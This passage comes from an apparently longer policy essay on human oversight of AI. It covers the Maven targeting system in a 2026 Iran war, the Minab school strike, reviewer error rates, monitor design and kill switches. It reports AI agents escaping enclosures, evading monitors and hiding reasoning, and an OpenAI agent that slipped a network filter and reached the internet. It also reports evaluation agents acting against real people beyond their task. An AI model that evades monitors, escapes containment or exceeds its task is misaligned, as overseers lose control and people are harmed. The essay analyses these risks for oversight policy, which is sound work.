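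*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite and drone footage and draw a yellow box around them. A user can pick a target, compare the distance, fuel and time for each weapon that could reach it, order the strike, and watch the result, all in the same program.

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, describing the assault as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000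 after a month. That is about one target every three minutes.

The average does not show how long anyone looked at each target, because people work in parallel and do much of the work beforehand. Defense One (2026) describes a six-step process in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. If reviewers had spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, seven of them working round the clock could have kept up.

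So careful approval was possible at that pace if there were enough people to do it. But Maven appeals because it needs fewer people. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, has said that before such software, staff spent about 3% of their time analysing data and the rest collecting it. Taken literally, this means 2,000 people did the analysis of 60 full-time analysts, so 20 people who did no collecting would still have only a third as much time for judgment. Cukor was probably speaking loosely, and the number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public.

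Officials insist that human approval was real. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in March, according to DefenseScoop, adding that AI could cut hours or days of work to seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for checking that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. Humans could make every final decision and still have very little time to check each target.

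### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, while O'Connor reports 156, including 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

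The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

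Human approval looks like a weak safeguard whichever account is right. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, so if staff followed it, a person accepted the school as a target. That person may have relied on the same old information as the software, and rereading an old file cannot reveal that a building's use has changed. Better information seems to have been available, since IBTimes UK also reports that US personnel knew within hours that the target was a school. Another person's approval would not have prevented the strike, but a check against recent images might have.

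Central Command seems to have drawn a similar lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the command tightened its procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That moves part of the checking from people to a second machine. This can work well if the second machine uses fresh data, but if both use the same database, they will share its errors.

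### How many errors reviewers catch

Although the researchers did not set out to measure it, the experiments with bird pictures and hotel reviews allow a rough estimate of how often people corrected the AI's errors and how often they spoiled its good answers. In both, the AI alone made 27 errors in every 100 answers. The teams made ten on the birds, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews the teams made 31, so people must have spoiled at least four good answers, plus one more for each error they corrected.

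As machines improve, reviewers of a defensive AI will more often be weaker than the AI they are checking, as the hotel-review group was, and they will have less time.

People can rely on a machine too little as well as too much. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much, while the radiologists in the experiment described earlier gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A general warning to be more sceptical might have helped the crews but would have made the radiologists perform worse. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports worries that people may rely too heavily on Maven. Training could address that only if it taught reviewers which recommendations to doubt.

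A person can also make a machine's error more dangerous by passing it on. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, describes a report that a human analyst wrote an intelligence analysis based on false claims from an AI model. An official who received it may have trusted it more because it came from a colleague. We can't tell from a single case in a news report how often such errors get through.

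Larry Lewis, who founded an AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and that whether a person or a machine decides matters much less. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and an AI system that copies current procedures can repeat such errors faster.

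Checking an action afterwards does not slow the defence. It cannot undo the harm, but it may prevent similar harm later. It can also test a vendor's promises. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after AI was introduced. The rise may have had other causes, but anyone who claims the software makes strikes more careful now has to explain it.

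### Vetoes depend on the monitor

Developers of AI agents that work on computers increasingly rely on vetoes. OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running sessions that reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because steps that each look harmless can together get around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false.

The user in this arrangement makes few decisions and has time for each, so the overhead is mostly computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a figure for it. On a fixed budget, an extra 20% leaves about 83% as much computing power for the work itself. A defender with a fifth more hardware than the attacker could run the monitoring without falling behind. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument allows for an overhead like this, as long as it stays constant.

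The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has found reasons to doubt that monitoring will remain reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had expected.

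One of these properties is visible reasoning. Many models write out their thinking before they act, so a monitor can read their reasoning as well as their actions. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when a tester asks them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could check only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

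In the network example, these changes would move a defender from the table's third row towards its fourth. The reviewer would still spend 25 minutes a day and clear every flag, so the daily routine wouldn't reveal the decline. To detect it, a defender would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor caught. Even a good score should be treated with caution, because AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The models in the tests were also told to hide or escape, so the results measure what models can do when asked but don't show how often a defensive AI would do it unasked.

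### Aims and limits set in advance

Limits avoid the mistakes a human reviewer might make in the moment, but a badly drawn limit causes the same mistake every time. A rule against firing into a civilian air corridor protects airliners and also protects an attacker who flies down the corridor. Attackers can discover such rules by testing them. Whoever writes the limit has to decide beforehand whether it is worse to risk shooting down an airliner or to let an attacker through.

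AISI had to make such a choice about its own tests. It had given AI agents internet access during cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, far beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and restarted most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. The pause lasted weeks, and the tighter access may also have made the tests less realistic, since it leaves agents with fewer of an attacker's tools.

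Suppliers can also set limits, but they may lose government customers by doing so, as a dispute over Maven shows. Maven's language features ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. CSIS reports that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

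SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their technology for classified networks, so a buyer that dislikes one company's limits can switch to another. Switching takes time, because a Pentagon official admitted that fitting a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work. A limit that applies to every supplier has to come from the buyer or from the law.

Aims are harder to get right than limits. Feldstein says that the targeting systems in use serve mainly to produce as many high-value military targets as possible, and that they do not address whether more strikes bring victory. By July, according to Axios, Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war went on. An army that destroys 13,000 targets in a month may be no closer to what its government wants, whereas a chess engine that wins a piece every few moves is nearly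 always winning the game. People can still contribute a great deal to choosing a war's aims, and they do so over weeks, so their slowness does almost no harm to the defence.

Setting limits on a system also does not give people control if it breaks them without anyone noticing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories rushed to lock down their agents after the break-outs of summer 2026, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do.

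### Stopping the system

OpenAI found in September 2026 that an AI agent can keep running long after it should have been stopped. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, recounts the company's own report. During training, the agent found a gap in its enclosure's network filter and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

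Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's procedure gave staff 30 minutes to show that an alert was false, after which they had to pause the run. The incident took five times as long. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

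In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop a model. A central system tracks every research job and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site also known as ifeng, monitoring models check a job's reasoning and actions, and depending on the risk they either raise an alarm or suspend the job themselves. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers that run the model look up its permission and refuse. This can take up to 35 seconds because those computers keep a temporary copy of the permissions, which may be slightly out of date.

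At the rate of the network example, a system could take about four more actions in 35 seconds and more than 1,000 in two and a half hours. If a missile battery faces 30 missiles in three minutes, about six would arrive in 35 seconds. The brake could end a series of wrong shots but would help little against a single one.

Control Room also stops output if it breaks down or if someone tampers with it. That is sensible in a laboratory, where an idle model harms nobody. If a defender copied the design, however, an attacker could switch off the defence by breaking the safeguard. Even if false alarms stopped a defensive system for only ten minutes a week, or 0.1% of the time, an attacker who could trigger the alarm would choose which ten minutes. A defender can reduce this risk by falling back on a simpler automatic system when the main one stops, but must then accept the simpler system's mistakes.

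American lawmakers want to make such brakes compulsory. Stan reports that a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or stop, while a Senate proposal would leave the switch with the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order in September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and regularly check that it works. Experts doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and a company may not control all of them.

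### What governments require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts from this review systems that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles. This exemption permits for close defence what Patriot and Aegis crews had long practised. Defense One reports that policy still requires people to select every target in planned strikes of the kind that Maven supports.

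International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

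Nine days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The call covers AI in general and does not specify which form of control would count. Promising human approval of every action would burden a signatory far more than promising to keep the ability to stop an AI system.

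If all sides had to keep people in control, doing so would no longer put a defender at a disadvantage, but compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same weapon may wait for approval on one setting and fire by itself on another, as Patriot does. A government could change the setting within minutes of the inspectors leaving, and criminal groups would not sign an agreement at all. A defender therefore has to plan for some opponents whose weapons fire without human approval, even if the talks in Geneva succeed.
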